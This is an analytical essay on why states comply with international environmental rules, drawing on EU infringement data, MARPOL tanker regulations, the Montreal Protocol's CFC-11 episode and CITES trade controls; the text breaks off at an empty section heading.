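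Environmental law produces more reasoned opinions than any of the EU's 22 other policy sectors. Adjusted for the number of directives in each sector, it is still one of the two worst, along with justice and home affairs. The habitats directive alone drew 152 reasoned opinions, the most of any EU law. The 1979 directive on wild birds drew 74, the one on environmental impact assessment 60 and the one on waste water 59. Börzel's explanation is that protecting a habitat means writing new rules and making farmers, builders and town councils follow them, whereas opening a market mostly means removing national rules.

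These findings seem to contradict the air pollution regressions, in which more capable states did worse. A plausible reason is that the studies count different things. Many violations of EU law are failures to draft or report national legislation, which competent officials can fix without shutting down industry such as oil fields. The threat of a fine may also make governments more willing to use their officials for compliance, but nobody has tested the two explanations against each other. The choice of capacity measure is unlikely to be the reason, because the bureaucratic quality rating correlates closely with the World Bank indicator used in those regressions.

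"Capacity" may also be the wrong name for what the bureaucratic rating measures. Featherstone and Cottakis (2019), in *Capacity or Culture?*, found that a state's autonomy from society matters more for compliance with EU law than its institutional capacity. The rating Börzel uses includes officials' independence from political pressure, so part of its apparent effect may come from autonomy.

### Why the newer eastern members did well

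Ten formerly communist states of central and eastern Europe joined the EU in 2004 and 2007. Their bureaucracies scored poorly, in some cases below Greece's, and many observers expected a wave of violations. But most complied about as well as the Netherlands, Finland or Sweden. In a regression on 25 members, older members received about 90% more reasoned opinions than newer ones that were similar in voting power, bureaucratic quality and the other factors in the model. Poland did worse than most of the newcomers, which fits the general pattern because it had many votes and a weak bureaucracy.

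Börzel attributes the good results to what happened before these states joined. To enter, they had to pass the existing body of EU law, and the EU gave them money and technical help to do it. Their governments set up central offices to track each law and used fast procedures that gave parliaments little say. A general rating of the civil service doesn't capture these small, efficient offices. The treaty terms created the capacity needed to meet them while the EU could still withhold membership, which the candidates badly wanted.

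Earlier enlargements give this some support. *Larger and More Law Abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier, 2016) found that new members complied better than old ones in three of the EU's four enlargement rounds. The exception was the southern round of the 1980s, whose new members had similarly weak administrations to the eastern states but hadn't had the same preparation. The Commission gave both southern and eastern newcomers a grace period before it began opening cases systematically, so early leniency doesn't easily explain why the eastern states did better.

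A study of 24 directives in four fields, including the environment, found that the gap between passing EU laws and applying them was no wider in the new member states than in the old ones, except in social policy. Critics had suspected that the eastern members passed the laws and then ignored them. The new members were ahead in passing the laws but not in applying them. Much of this evidence comes from consultants' reports of uneven quality.

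### The cases that nobody opened

All these figures count only violations that the Commission found and decided to pursue. The Commission relies heavily on complaints and governments' own reports, and it has wide discretion over which cases to open. Powerful states have more recorded violations than weaker ones. Any leniency toward them would lower their count, so the true effect of power could be larger than the estimate.

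In 2007 Börzel also surveyed the legal experts at the 15 older members' missions to the EU, and 14 replied. More than two-thirds saw no systematic bias towards particular states. They named France, Greece and Italy as the worst compliers and Denmark, Finland and Sweden as the best, which matches the data. These answers make the data more credible, though the experts may have based their opinions partly on the Commission's published figures.

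Comparisons over time are much less reliable. Börzel divides the number of reasoned opinions each year by the number of opportunities to break EU law (the number of laws multiplied by the number of member states). This rate rose from about 0.2 per 100 opportunities in 1978 to 0.55 in 1994, then fell below 0.1 by 2012. Börzel considers the fall a real improvement, mainly because new directives increasingly made technical changes to existing ones and so were easier to carry out.

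*Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone, 2022) argues that the Commission came to enforce EU law less vigorously. The letters of formal notice it sent fell by 67%, from 1,952 in 2004 (about 78 per member state) to 643 in 2018 (about 23). Its referrals to the Court of Justice fell from 259 in 2004 to 34 in 2016. Over the same period, complaints from the public reached record levels, and national courts sent the Court more questions about EU law. The Commission said it was concentrating on serious violations, but its cases did not go to larger panels of judges, as important cases normally do. It also kept winning about 90% of its cases, so it wasn't simply dropping the weak ones.

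Kelemen and Pavone interviewed 24 people, 17 of them Commission insiders, to find out why. José Manuel Barroso became the Commission's president in 2004, hoping to win governments' support for new laws. At summits, prime ministers complained to him about cases he often knew nothing about, so he began bringing briefings on them. His Commission then introduced EU Pilot, which required officials to hold a private discussion with the government concerned before opening most formal cases. One former official said that governments liked the system "because they get off the hook". Officials could close a file without consulting the Commission's lawyers, and complainants had no part in the discussion.

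Some of these witnesses were lawyers who had lost influence, so they may have exaggerated. Some discussions also cleared up misunderstandings. But several officials, including some who approved of the new approach, independently described the scenes at the summits. When the Commission made EU Pilot optional in 2016, the number of cases it opened at its own discretion recovered only partly.

The Commission kept all its formal powers throughout, including the power to ask for fines, but a government caught breaking the law became less likely to face a case. The same could happen with any law the Commission enforces, including the EU's rules on AI.

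The Commission's retreat from enforcement began in 2004, so it cannot explain why the ratio of cases to laws and member states started falling in the mid-1990s, when the Commission was still opening more cases. That earlier fall isn't firm evidence of better compliance either. The number of laws and members grew so fast that the ratio could have fallen because the Commission's investigators didn't keep up. Comparisons between states are more reliable, since Kelemen and Pavone found that the retreat benefited almost every member and Börzel's regressions compare states within the same year.

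More recent evidence on the environment also makes it hard to treat fewer cases as a sign of better compliance. *Non-compliance with environmental laws harms society and nature* (2025), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, reports that the Commission's own July 2025 review described a widening gap in how members apply and enforce environmental law.

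## Oil discharges from tankers: limits on discharge and rules on equipment

EU members complied unequally with the same laws because their administrations and politics differed. Oil pollution from tankers allows the opposite comparison, because the same states and companies faced two kinds of rule about it and broke one far more often than the other. This is probably the clearest evidence that treaty design matters. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell 1994, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's 2007 *International Law and International Relations*) makes the comparison.

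The pollution came from routine work as well as accidents. After a tanker delivers its cargo, some oil sticks to the tank walls. Crews used to fill some of the empty tanks with seawater as ballast, wash the others with it, and pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching the next loading port. Mitchell (1995) puts the loss at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average tanker's voyage, in a later teaching case, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*. Tankers were dumping a million tons or more each year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

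### Limits on discharge

A 1954 convention limited the oil content of discharges near coasts. In 1969 governments agreed on three stricter limits, which took effect in 1978 and became part of MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships:

- Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge may leave no visible trace of oil.
- Farther out, a tanker may discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile.
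- Over a whole ballast voyage, it may discharge no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons of oil and has 400 tons left on its tank walls, the third limit is 6.7 tons, so the crew has to keep about 98% of the residue on board. Shell had developed a cheap way to do this, called "load on top". The crew collects the oily water in one tank, lets the oil float to the surface, drains the water from beneath it and loads the next cargo on top of what remains. The method required no new equipment, and the oil industry supported the limits.

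Violations were hard to detect. Captains had to record their discharges in a book, but this relied on them to incriminate themselves. Otherwise, a government had to find a slick using ships or aircraft, identify the tanker responsible, and show how much oil the discharge had contained. The third limit offered a simpler check, because an inspector at a loading port could presume that a tanker arriving with perfectly clean tanks had dumped its residue at sea. But the loading ports were in oil-exporting states, most of which cared little about marine pollution, and a port that inspected tankers risked losing business to one that didn't. An official whom Mitchell interviewed knew of no prosecution based on this limit.

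Violators were just as hard to punish. For discharges on the high seas, the state that found the evidence had to send it to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Many tankers rarely visited their flag state's ports, and a strict flag state could expect to lose owners and their fees to other registries. Fewer than 15% of the cases referred to flag states ended in a fine. Port and coastal states fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected between 1983 and 1990, and dropped 36% of the cases in their own waters for lack of evidence.

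The average fine never exceeded $7,000. Multiplying that by the 15% gives an expected fine of roughly $1,000 at most, even for a discharge already detected and reported to the flag state. In the two-part test, both the chance of detection (p) and the resulting loss (s) were small.

### Rules on equipment

By the early 1970s, American officials thought crews could violate the limits too easily and began to press for rules on how owners built and equipped their tankers. Negotiators settled on two technologies. Segregated ballast tanks carry only ballast water and have their own pipes, so the water never touches the cargo. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, so more of the residue goes ashore with the cargo.

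A 1973 conference voted 30 to 7 to require segregated ballast on large new tankers. The opponents were France and Japan, which built ships, and Denmark, Germany, Greece, Norway and Sweden, which had many independent tanker owners. A second conference in 1978 extended the rules. Large tankers built before 1980 needed either segregated ballast or crude oil washing, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast, and later ones needed both.

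An owner could hardly break these rules alone, because a shipyard had to build the tanker and a classification society, a private body that inspects ships and certifies their construction, had to approve it. An insurer would want that approval before covering the ship, and the flag state, or a classification society acting for it, had to issue a pollution prevention certificate. Any port could then check the certificate and the equipment, and MARPOL obliged port states to detain a tanker that did not comply or bar it from entry. Detention cost several thousand dollars a day, and fitting the missing equipment could cost millions.

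The equipment rules also gave inspectors far fewer events to watch. A tanker that makes ten trips a year for 30 years has 300 chances to exceed the total discharge limit, but its owner decides only once whether to build it with the required tanks.

### What Mitchell found

Mitchell counts compliance separately for each provision, because a single figure for the whole treaty would hide the difference between them. The two sets of rules applied to the same governments and companies over the same period, so differences in power or wealth between states can't explain why compliance was higher with one set. If cost alone determined compliance, it would have been higher with the discharge limits.

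In a 1991 register of the world's tankers, more than 98% of the tankers that needed segregated ballast had it, and compliance with the crude oil washing rule was 99%. The evidence on discharges is less exact because most happened out of sight, but a large share of tankers neither used load on top nor met the discharge limits.

| Method | Effect on the operator's costs per voyage | What operators did |
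|---|---|---|
| Load on top | Saves almost $15,000 if the operator owns the oil | Oil companies cut their discharges, but independent carriers cut theirs far less |
| Crude oil washing | Saves about $9,000 | 99% of tankers complied |
| Segregated ballast | Adds about $1,500 | More than 98% of tankers complied |

Financial incentives explain the first row well. Oil companies usually owned their cargo and lost money when they dumped it. Independent carriers were paid for the oil they loaded, regardless of how much they delivered, so they gained little by saving it. Oil companies also cut their discharges after the 1973 price rise, years before the new limits took effect. The evidence from crude oil washing is mixed. Many companies adopted it before the deadline to save oil, but independent carriers also installed it, even though they had not adopted load on top.

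Segregated ballast is the strongest evidence that the treaty changed what tanker owners did. It added about $5 million to the price of a tanker, took up cargo space and brought the owner no benefit. Almost all the owners who had to install it did so, although one analyst had predicted in 1978 that compliance would be "negligible". The timing of their purchases also followed the treaty's dates. In the terms used for the air pollution protocols, this was a deep commitment that the parties kept.

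The result partly supports the enforcement school, because the threatened loss was large and credible. But if owners had complied mainly out of fear of punishment, some would probably have tested the inspectors first, and there was no early wave of violations. Mitchell concludes that most owners saw no way to get an illegal tanker built, classified and insured. The two-part test doesn't capture this, because it assumes that violation is possible.

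### Tankers from states with little capacity

Many owners register their ships under "flags of convenience", in countries that charge low fees and do little supervision. According to Payne, 94% of American oil imports once travelled mainly in such tankers. If compliance had depended on those countries' inspectors, the equipment rules should have failed for much of the fleet.

That can't have happened on any large scale, because fewer than 2% of tankers were in violation. Even if a third of the tankers had flown the flags of states with almost no inspectors, and every violation had occurred among them, about 94% of those tankers would still have complied.

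The treaty made this possible by requiring almost no capacity of the flag state (r in the two-part test). A government without marine engineers could let a classification society survey its ships and issue the certificates. The societies already inspected tankers for insurers, so they only had to add a few checks for pollution equipment.

Ports in richer countries did the rest of the enforcement. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European states agreed that each would inspect 25% of the ships entering its ports. All 14 came to check pollution certificates routinely, including several that had voted against segregated ballast. Owners could not avoid the rules by registering ships in countries outside the treaty. The US National Academies explain that port states may demand compliance as a condition of entry, so ships of non-members gain no advantage. A few strict ports were enough to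 influence owners who wanted to trade with large oil importers.

Port inspection can't fully replace a competent flag state. Inspectors must accept a valid certificate unless they have "clear grounds" to doubt it (US Coast Guard 1995), so a substandard ship can pass if its certificate was issued carelessly or dishonestly. Certificates seem to have improved with practice. In reports to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, the share of certificates that were missing or inaccurate fell from 9% in 1984 to 1% in 1990.

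Maintenance is harder to certify than construction. *Recent Developments in Tanker Control in International Law* describes accidents in which investigators found faulty equipment on ships that reputable classification societies had approved. Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations* cites a 1993 European Commission report that blamed some flag states for not ensuring that ships met international standards.

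The arrangement also depends on owners needing respectable insurers and access to rich countries' ports. Russia has bought older tankers to avoid Western limits on the price of its oil, and the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2024) found that this "shadow fleet" was ageing and poorly insured, and carried close to 70% of Russia's seaborne oil exports. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that more than 1,600 of the world's almost 7,500 tankers carried sanctioned oil between January 2021 and November 2023. These ships may well still have segregated ballast tanks, since owners don't usually rebuild a hull to remove them, but the insurers who would once have worried about the ships' condition have lost much of their influence. Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* proposes getting flag states to demand adequate insurance, which would make the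 system depend again on flag states, which port inspection had allowed it to bypass.

### American pressure and a concentrated industry

The United States strongly influenced the equipment rules. Before both conferences, it threatened to impose its own requirements, and the US Coast Guard drew up design and equipment regulations for foreign tankers using American ports. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, attributes the tougher regime largely to leadership passing from Britain to the United States, which was more committed and much more powerful.

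American power doesn't explain the later compliance as easily. The United States built fewer than 5% of new tankers, registered fewer than 7% and took less than 20% of world oil imports. Japan had larger shares of all three and had opposed the requirement. Mitchell argues that under American rules alone, owners would have equipped only enough ships to serve the American market. This argument may understate American influence, since an owner might pay extra for a tanker that could trade anywhere, but that seems unlikely to explain compliance above 98%.

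The way governments punished violations also suggests that the treaty mattered. No state detained ships for equipment violations until MARPOL took effect in 1983, not even the United States, which had long had the practical means. If governments had simply come to care more about the environment, fines for illegal discharges should have risen at about the same time, but they didn't rise much. The treaty seems to have worked by giving willing states the legal power to detain ships.

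The structure of the industry is a more serious qualification. Owners needed a handful of shipyards, insurers and classification societies to put a tanker into service, and no treaty had created these organisations. Negotiators designed a rule that made use of them, but could do so only because the industry was already concentrated. Mitchell warns that wildlife and habitats rarely offer such a solution, and a later article, *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, stresses that researchers must account for a problem's structure before crediting a treaty's design. Large-scale AI computing may offer a similar point of control, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes overseeing computing that uses thousands of specialised chips.

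### Results or actions

*What Factors are Associated with Multilateral Environmental Agreement Noncompliance*, a study from Virginia Tech, found, however, that people who work on environmental treaties overwhelmingly preferred obligations to reach an outcome over obligations to take a particular action. They blamed non-compliance mainly on governments that negotiate without consulting their own ministries and so make promises that are impractical at home. An outcome rule lets such a government choose a method it can manage.

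That is a good reason for flexibility, but the study measured preferences, and according to the study, more research is needed to show which design produces better compliance. The tanker limits were flexible, practical and favored by the industry, yet many operators ignored them because nobody could reliably measure their discharges. Measurement isn't enough either, since European governments measured their emissions fairly well and still exceeded their air pollution ceilings.

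Equipment rules have the opposite weakness: a state or company can comply without solving the problem. The rules on ballast water, which can carry harmful species between oceans, may be an example. Chen argues in *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges* that regulators enforce the approval of treatment systems but not the quality of the water that ships release.

The equipment probably reduced pollution from tankers. Most experts agreed by the early 1990s that deliberate discharges had declined since MARPOL took effect, and segregated ballast works whether or not the crew cares about pollution. But the equipment was expensive, and Mitchell concedes that the costs may have exceeded the benefits.

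Ships still discharge oil illegally, though much of this oil is not cargo residue from tankers. *The Illegal Discharge of Oil at Sea* (2011) cites a 2002 estimate that such pollution killed 300,000 seabirds a year off Atlantic Canada. Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Reaffirms, Expands Vessel Pollution Initiative* reports that a US prosecutor described an "epidemic" of violations in which crews deliberately disabled pollution equipment. A port inspector can confirm that a device is on board, but not that the crew used it at sea.

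Ships' record books were a poor way to get crews to admit illegal discharges, but they gave American prosecutors a partial remedy. The United States can't directly prosecute a foreign ship for a discharge on the high seas. But as the shipping newspaper TradeWinds explains, a captain who leaves the discharge out of the record book and then presents the book at an American port commits an offence within American jurisdiction.

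## The ozone treaty: payments, trade limits and measurements of the air

Gases that damage the ozone layer are easier to trace than oil discharged from a tanker. They spread through the whole atmosphere and many last for decades, so scientists can measure them far from any factory. In 2018 such measurements exposed a large violation of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits these gases.

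The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, carry chlorine up to it, and the chlorine destroys ozone. Industry first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Governments have amended the treaty several times, and it now covers all three groups of chemicals.

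### Later deadlines, payments and trade limits

Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got later deadlines.

| | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | End by 1996 | Halve by 2005, end by 2010 |
| HCFCs | End by 2020 | End by 2030 |
| HFCs | Cut by 85% by 2036, for most | Cut by 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

Since 1991 richer countries have also paid into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of converting factories in developing countries and helps pay for the officials who run the phase-out. In the two-part test, the Fund raises capacity (k) and lowers the net cost of complying (c). China, the world's largest producer of these chemicals, has received the largest share. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes the administration China built: a group linking 17 ministries and agencies, production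 quotas, import and export licences, and an office to manage the Fund's projects.

Trade limits made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Parties could not trade CFCs with a non-party, or import products from it that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, unless it showed that it was meeting the treaty's limits anyway. Every state eventually joined, so the selection effect is weaker here than in Europe's air pollution protocols. But that also leaves no lasting holdouts to compare with the members, and it is hard to tell how many states joined because of the trade limits and how many for the payments.

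Another party, the treaty's secretariat or the violator itself can bring a case of non-compliance to an Implementation Committee of ten parties. All the parties then decide whether to offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the violator's treaty privileges. They have always decided by consensus, although a contested seat on the committee raised the prospect of a first vote in July 2026, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

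Parties have cut their production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals by roughly 98% since 1990. Yang describes compliance before 2018 as nearly full, with many countries ahead of schedule. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have also met their first targets for cutting HFCs.

Cheap substitutes made this easier. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* lists financial aid, the small number of sources and profitable alternatives among the suggested reasons for the treaty's success. Some of the cuts would probably have happened without the treaty, but companies would also have had less reason to invest in substitutes, so it is difficult to say how deep the commitment was.

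The payments may now be falling behind what developing countries need. In 2023 the parties gave the Fund just under $1 billion, its largest replenishment until then, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is 41% to 57% of the estimate.

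### Russia and its neighbours miss the 1996 deadline

Russia and several other post-communist states did not count as developing countries, so they had to meet the earlier deadline and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. In 1995, with their economies in crisis, Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the other parties that they might miss the deadline and asked for more time.

The Implementation Committee treated the request for an extension as a warning of non-compliance. The parties asked for detailed phase-out plans, linked international aid to progress on those plans and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals over its objections. Most of the aid came from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund that expected recipients to work with the committee. Donors later paid to close Russia's CFC factories through a scheme the World Bank organised. Production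 stopped in December 2000, almost five years late.

By 1998 the parties were using a standard formula for such cases. A country that kept to its schedule of cuts would receive aid and count as a party in good standing. If it fell behind, the others could consider stopping its supply of the chemicals.

This case supports both schools. The governments lacked money, as the management school would expect, and they complied once they received it. But the aid came with conditions and a threat, as the enforcement school would recommend. No country in this group received money without conditions or faced pressure without an offer of help, so the effects of aid and pressure can't be cleanly separated. Russia's factories kept running for five years under the export restrictions and closed when donors paid for the closures, which suggests that pressure alone was not enough. The conditions probably gave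 donors some confidence that their money would lead to real closures. The EU later combined help and pressure in a similar way with its eastern candidates.

The economic collapse also reduced demand for refrigerators and everything else that used CFCs, so neither aid nor pressure deserves all the credit.

### How scientists noticed the CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11 was mainly used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the worldwide ban took full effect in 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but these leaks should shrink each year as the stock runs down.

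Scientists can estimate worldwide emissions without asking any government. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys a small, fairly predictable share of the CFC-11 each year, so

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere destroys 100,000 tonnes of a gas in a year but the amount in the air falls by only 45,000 tonnes. Someone must have emitted the other 55,000. If the fall then slows to 30,000 tonnes a year while destruction stays the same, emissions must have risen to 70,000.

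In May 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported measurements from remote stations run by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. The concentration of CFC-11 had fallen by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 ± 0.2 a year in the two years to mid-2017. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25%, after 2012. (The ranges are one standard deviation either way.)

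Changes in the winds could have caused part of the slowdown, and more detailed models suggested that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half the original estimate. But two other observations made the increase hard to dismiss. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which points to a new source in the north. And at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with other industrial gases that come largely from East Asia, which it had not done before 2013.

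Someone was making CFC-11 again. The main innocent explanation for the rise was leaks from old foam, but the share of the stock leaking each year would have had to double over 15 years, which Montzka and colleagues thought improbable. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, later found that the stock of old CFC-11 was larger than recent assessments had suggested but still could not explain the increase after 2012.

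### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, was the first to trace the CFC-11 to China. Its investigators bought chemical samples online and found CFC-11 in the ready-mixed liquids that manufacturers use to make rigid foam. They also found a plausible motive. China had tightened fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and, to comply with the treaty, had begun in 2013 to phase out HCFC-141b, the usual replacement for CFC-11 in foam. The price of HCFCs rose, which made the banned chemical more profitable to use, and some small manufacturers secretly went back to it.

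The EIA put China's emissions at roughly 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year, enough to explain most of the worldwide increase. Two stations downwind, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, provided better evidence. They take frequent readings, and scientists use weather models to trace the polluted air to its source. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found that emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

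This was at least 40–60% of the global increase. The rest might have come from other parts of China or other countries. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in any other region they could observe, but much of the world had no suitable stations.

### What the Chinese authorities did

At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegates condemned the EIA's report as "baseless accusations" and said that their own investigation did not support it. Samoa said that cheating by large producers would waste the efforts of small island states, and Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep supporting the Fund at its current level.

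By November China's position had changed. Its delegates admitted to an "extremely weak" system for monitoring these chemicals and described a national campaign that had inspected 1,172 companies. China gave a fuller account the next year, which UNEP circulated as *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019):

- Authorities dismantled three hidden CFC-11 plants, one of them behind a seafood workshop, and found about 43 tonnes of the gas.
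- They fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan (roughly $200,000) for using it.
- A second campaign, in the summer of 2019, inspected 656 foam companies and their suppliers, and took suspect samples from 37 of them.
- Inspectors received portable detectors, and the ministry built six regional testing laboratories.
- Supervisors were stationed at all 16 plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient of CFC-11, as a by-product.

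The first criminal conviction showed that inspectors had missed a large amount of CFC-11. According to the court record on InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, an insulation company in Zhejiang province bought 849.5 tonnes of it between August 2017 and June 2019. That is about 20 times what the authorities found at the three plants, and the company was still buying months after the first campaign ended. The court fined the company 700,000 yuan and sent its legal representative to prison for ten months. Only about three tonnes escaped during production, so nearly all the rest stayed in the company's products and would leak out later.

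Even so, CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, or 26%, in a single year, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021).

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | During the rise | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 5 | 69 ± 5 (2014–2018) | 52 ± 5 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | About 15 (2014–2017) | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

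Eastern China accounted for 60% ± 30% of the fall in CFC-11 emissions since 2014–2017, so emissions probably fell elsewhere too. If production stays low, the damage to the ozone layer should be small, although the illegal production may have added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the stock of CFC-11 that will leak out in future.

Montzka and colleagues think tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall. The 43 tonnes seized can't explain it directly, since they estimate that illegal producers made 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. If enforcement worked, it worked mainly by deterring producers who were never caught.

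The timing fits this only partly. Some carbon tetrachloride escapes when factories make CFC-11. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements that put the region's carbon tetrachloride emissions at 11,900 tonnes in 2014, 8,800 in 2017 and 6,000 in 2018. Illegal production may therefore have begun to decline before anyone published the evidence, though the uncertainties are large.

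### A capable state that was not looking

China's official figures did not show the violation. Its regulators concentrated on about 50 registered producers, with quotas and frequent inspections, while the illegal use was spread across a foam industry of many small companies. Yang adds that the regulators did not expect CFC-11 to return and lacked the equipment and procedures to find it in a chemical blend. Authorities still uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018 and seized 84 tonnes, according to the state newspaper China Daily. Local inspectors had therefore found part of the problem, but only the atmospheric measurements showed how large it was.

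Once the problem was public, China had the officials, laboratories and police to act on it within months. A state with a very weak administration might have been unable to do much with the same evidence. But capacity alone had not been enough, because China had most of it throughout the years when emissions were rising.

Norway, also a capable state, had put off acting on its air pollution target for years. The most likely reason for the difference is how much each government stood to lose by complying. In Norway, the oil industry was an obstacle. China's government gained little from letting small foam companies save money on a banned chemical, and it had a reputation and a large share of the Fund to protect. In 2018 the parties told the secretariat to consult the Fund about illegal production, which made financial penalties or extra help possible, according to Climate Home News' *China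 faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. In the end China avoided both a formal finding against it and a penalty.

Better information therefore seems to help most when a government can act on it and has no strong reason not to. This may be partly why statistical studies find no average effect from treaties' transparency terms. It also matters who collects the information. NOAA did not need China's permission to sample the air over Hawaii, and the treaty's own reporting system would probably have kept showing full compliance. Even so, more than five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication.

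### What the stations still miss

Newer measurements have found other emissions that official figures don't explain, and it is often unclear whether anyone is breaking the rules.

Li and colleagues, for example, took about 12,000 air samples at two sites in eastern China and estimated carbon tetrachloride emissions of 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes a year in 2021–2022, after the government had stationed supervisors at plants that make the gas as a by-product. China had reported using 120 tonnes in 2021 for purposes that release the gas. But the treaty allows factories to use carbon tetrachloride as a feedstock, a raw material for other chemicals, and does not control what they produce by accident. Li and colleagues also found high concentrations in exhaust from machinery and chemical manufacturers, which nobody had previously identified as sources.

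The same exemption covers CFCs that factories turn into HFCs. Governments must report feedstock production, but not by-products or chemicals that a plant makes and uses up within a single process. In *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, Bourguet and Lickley (2024) attribute 90% (82–94%) of 2015–2019 emissions of CFC-113, a minor gas, to the manufacture of a common refrigerant. They infer that a large and growing amount of feedstock production goes unreported, probably in developing countries. Their model relies on uncertain assumptions about how factories operate, and companies publish little that could test them. In November 2025 the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

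A UN climate scheme once paid factories to destroy HFC-23, a by-product that is a potent greenhouse gas, and some factories deliberately made more of it to get paid again. Unexpected emissions of the gas have appeared since 2022, and Yang notes that suspicion has again fallen on China.

Scientists can sometimes tell that emissions have risen but not where. Western, Redington and colleagues (2022), in *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, found that worldwide emissions of this foam-blowing gas rose by 3,000 ± 1,200 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020, although reported production was falling. Emissions appeared to fall in the regions with adequate monitoring stations, but those regions accounted for only about 30% of the world total. The increase could have come from the legal scrapping of old refrigerators or from unreported production, which may be illegal.

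The parties have been slow to fill these gaps. In 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations, and IISD reports that they were still discussing the unmonitored regions in 2025. If the illegal foam industry had been far from Gosan and Hateruma, scientists would still have known that someone was making CFC-11 but might never have found out who.

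## Trade in endangered species: countries with little capacity to enforce

Many governments lack the inspectors and laboratories that China used against CFC-11, and the European and shipping cases offer little evidence about such governments. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), in force since 1975, offers more. Its 185 parties include nearly every state, from Switzerland to Somalia, and all of them must control what crosses their borders.

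### Permits, grades and suspensions

The convention works through permits. Parties ban international commercial trade in Appendix I species and allow trade in Appendix II species if it doesn't threaten their survival. Exporters need a permit for species on either list, and importers also need one for Appendix I species. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025) explains that each party has a management authority that issues permits and a scientific authority that advises it. Customs officers then have to check the permits against the actual animals, skins and timber. The Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026) counts more than 40,900 regulated species, most of them plants.

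InforMEA's *Percentage of Parties with legislation in Category 1 under CITES NLP* describes four minimum requirements for national law that the parties to CITES agreed on in 1992. A party's laws must name the two authorities, prohibit trade that breaks the convention, penalise that trade, and let officials confiscate the goods. The convention's secretariat reviews the laws, and the parties' Standing Committee grades them. Category 1 laws meet all four requirements, Category 2 laws meet one to three, and Category 3 laws meet none.

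In February 2025, 118 parties (64%) were in Category 1, according to CITES (2025). The other 67 were in lower categories or had joined recently. Of the parties listed alphabetically from Afghanistan to Mali, 27 were in Category 2 and 12 in Category 3. The Philippines has since moved to Category 1, according to its fisheries bureau, BFAR (2026).

A party that makes no progress on its laws gets formal warnings. The Standing Committee can then recommend that all other parties stop commercial trade with it in listed species, and the suspension starts after 60 days unless the party acts. Importing countries enforce the suspension, much as the richer ports enforced the tanker rules. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2008), for example, treated commercial export permits from suspended countries as invalid.

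In May 2024, CITES counted 34 parties under a recommendation to suspend trade. Parties can face suspension for missing laws, but also for failing to file reports or to control the ivory trade, so the total does not measure missing laws alone.

### Where listing a species helped

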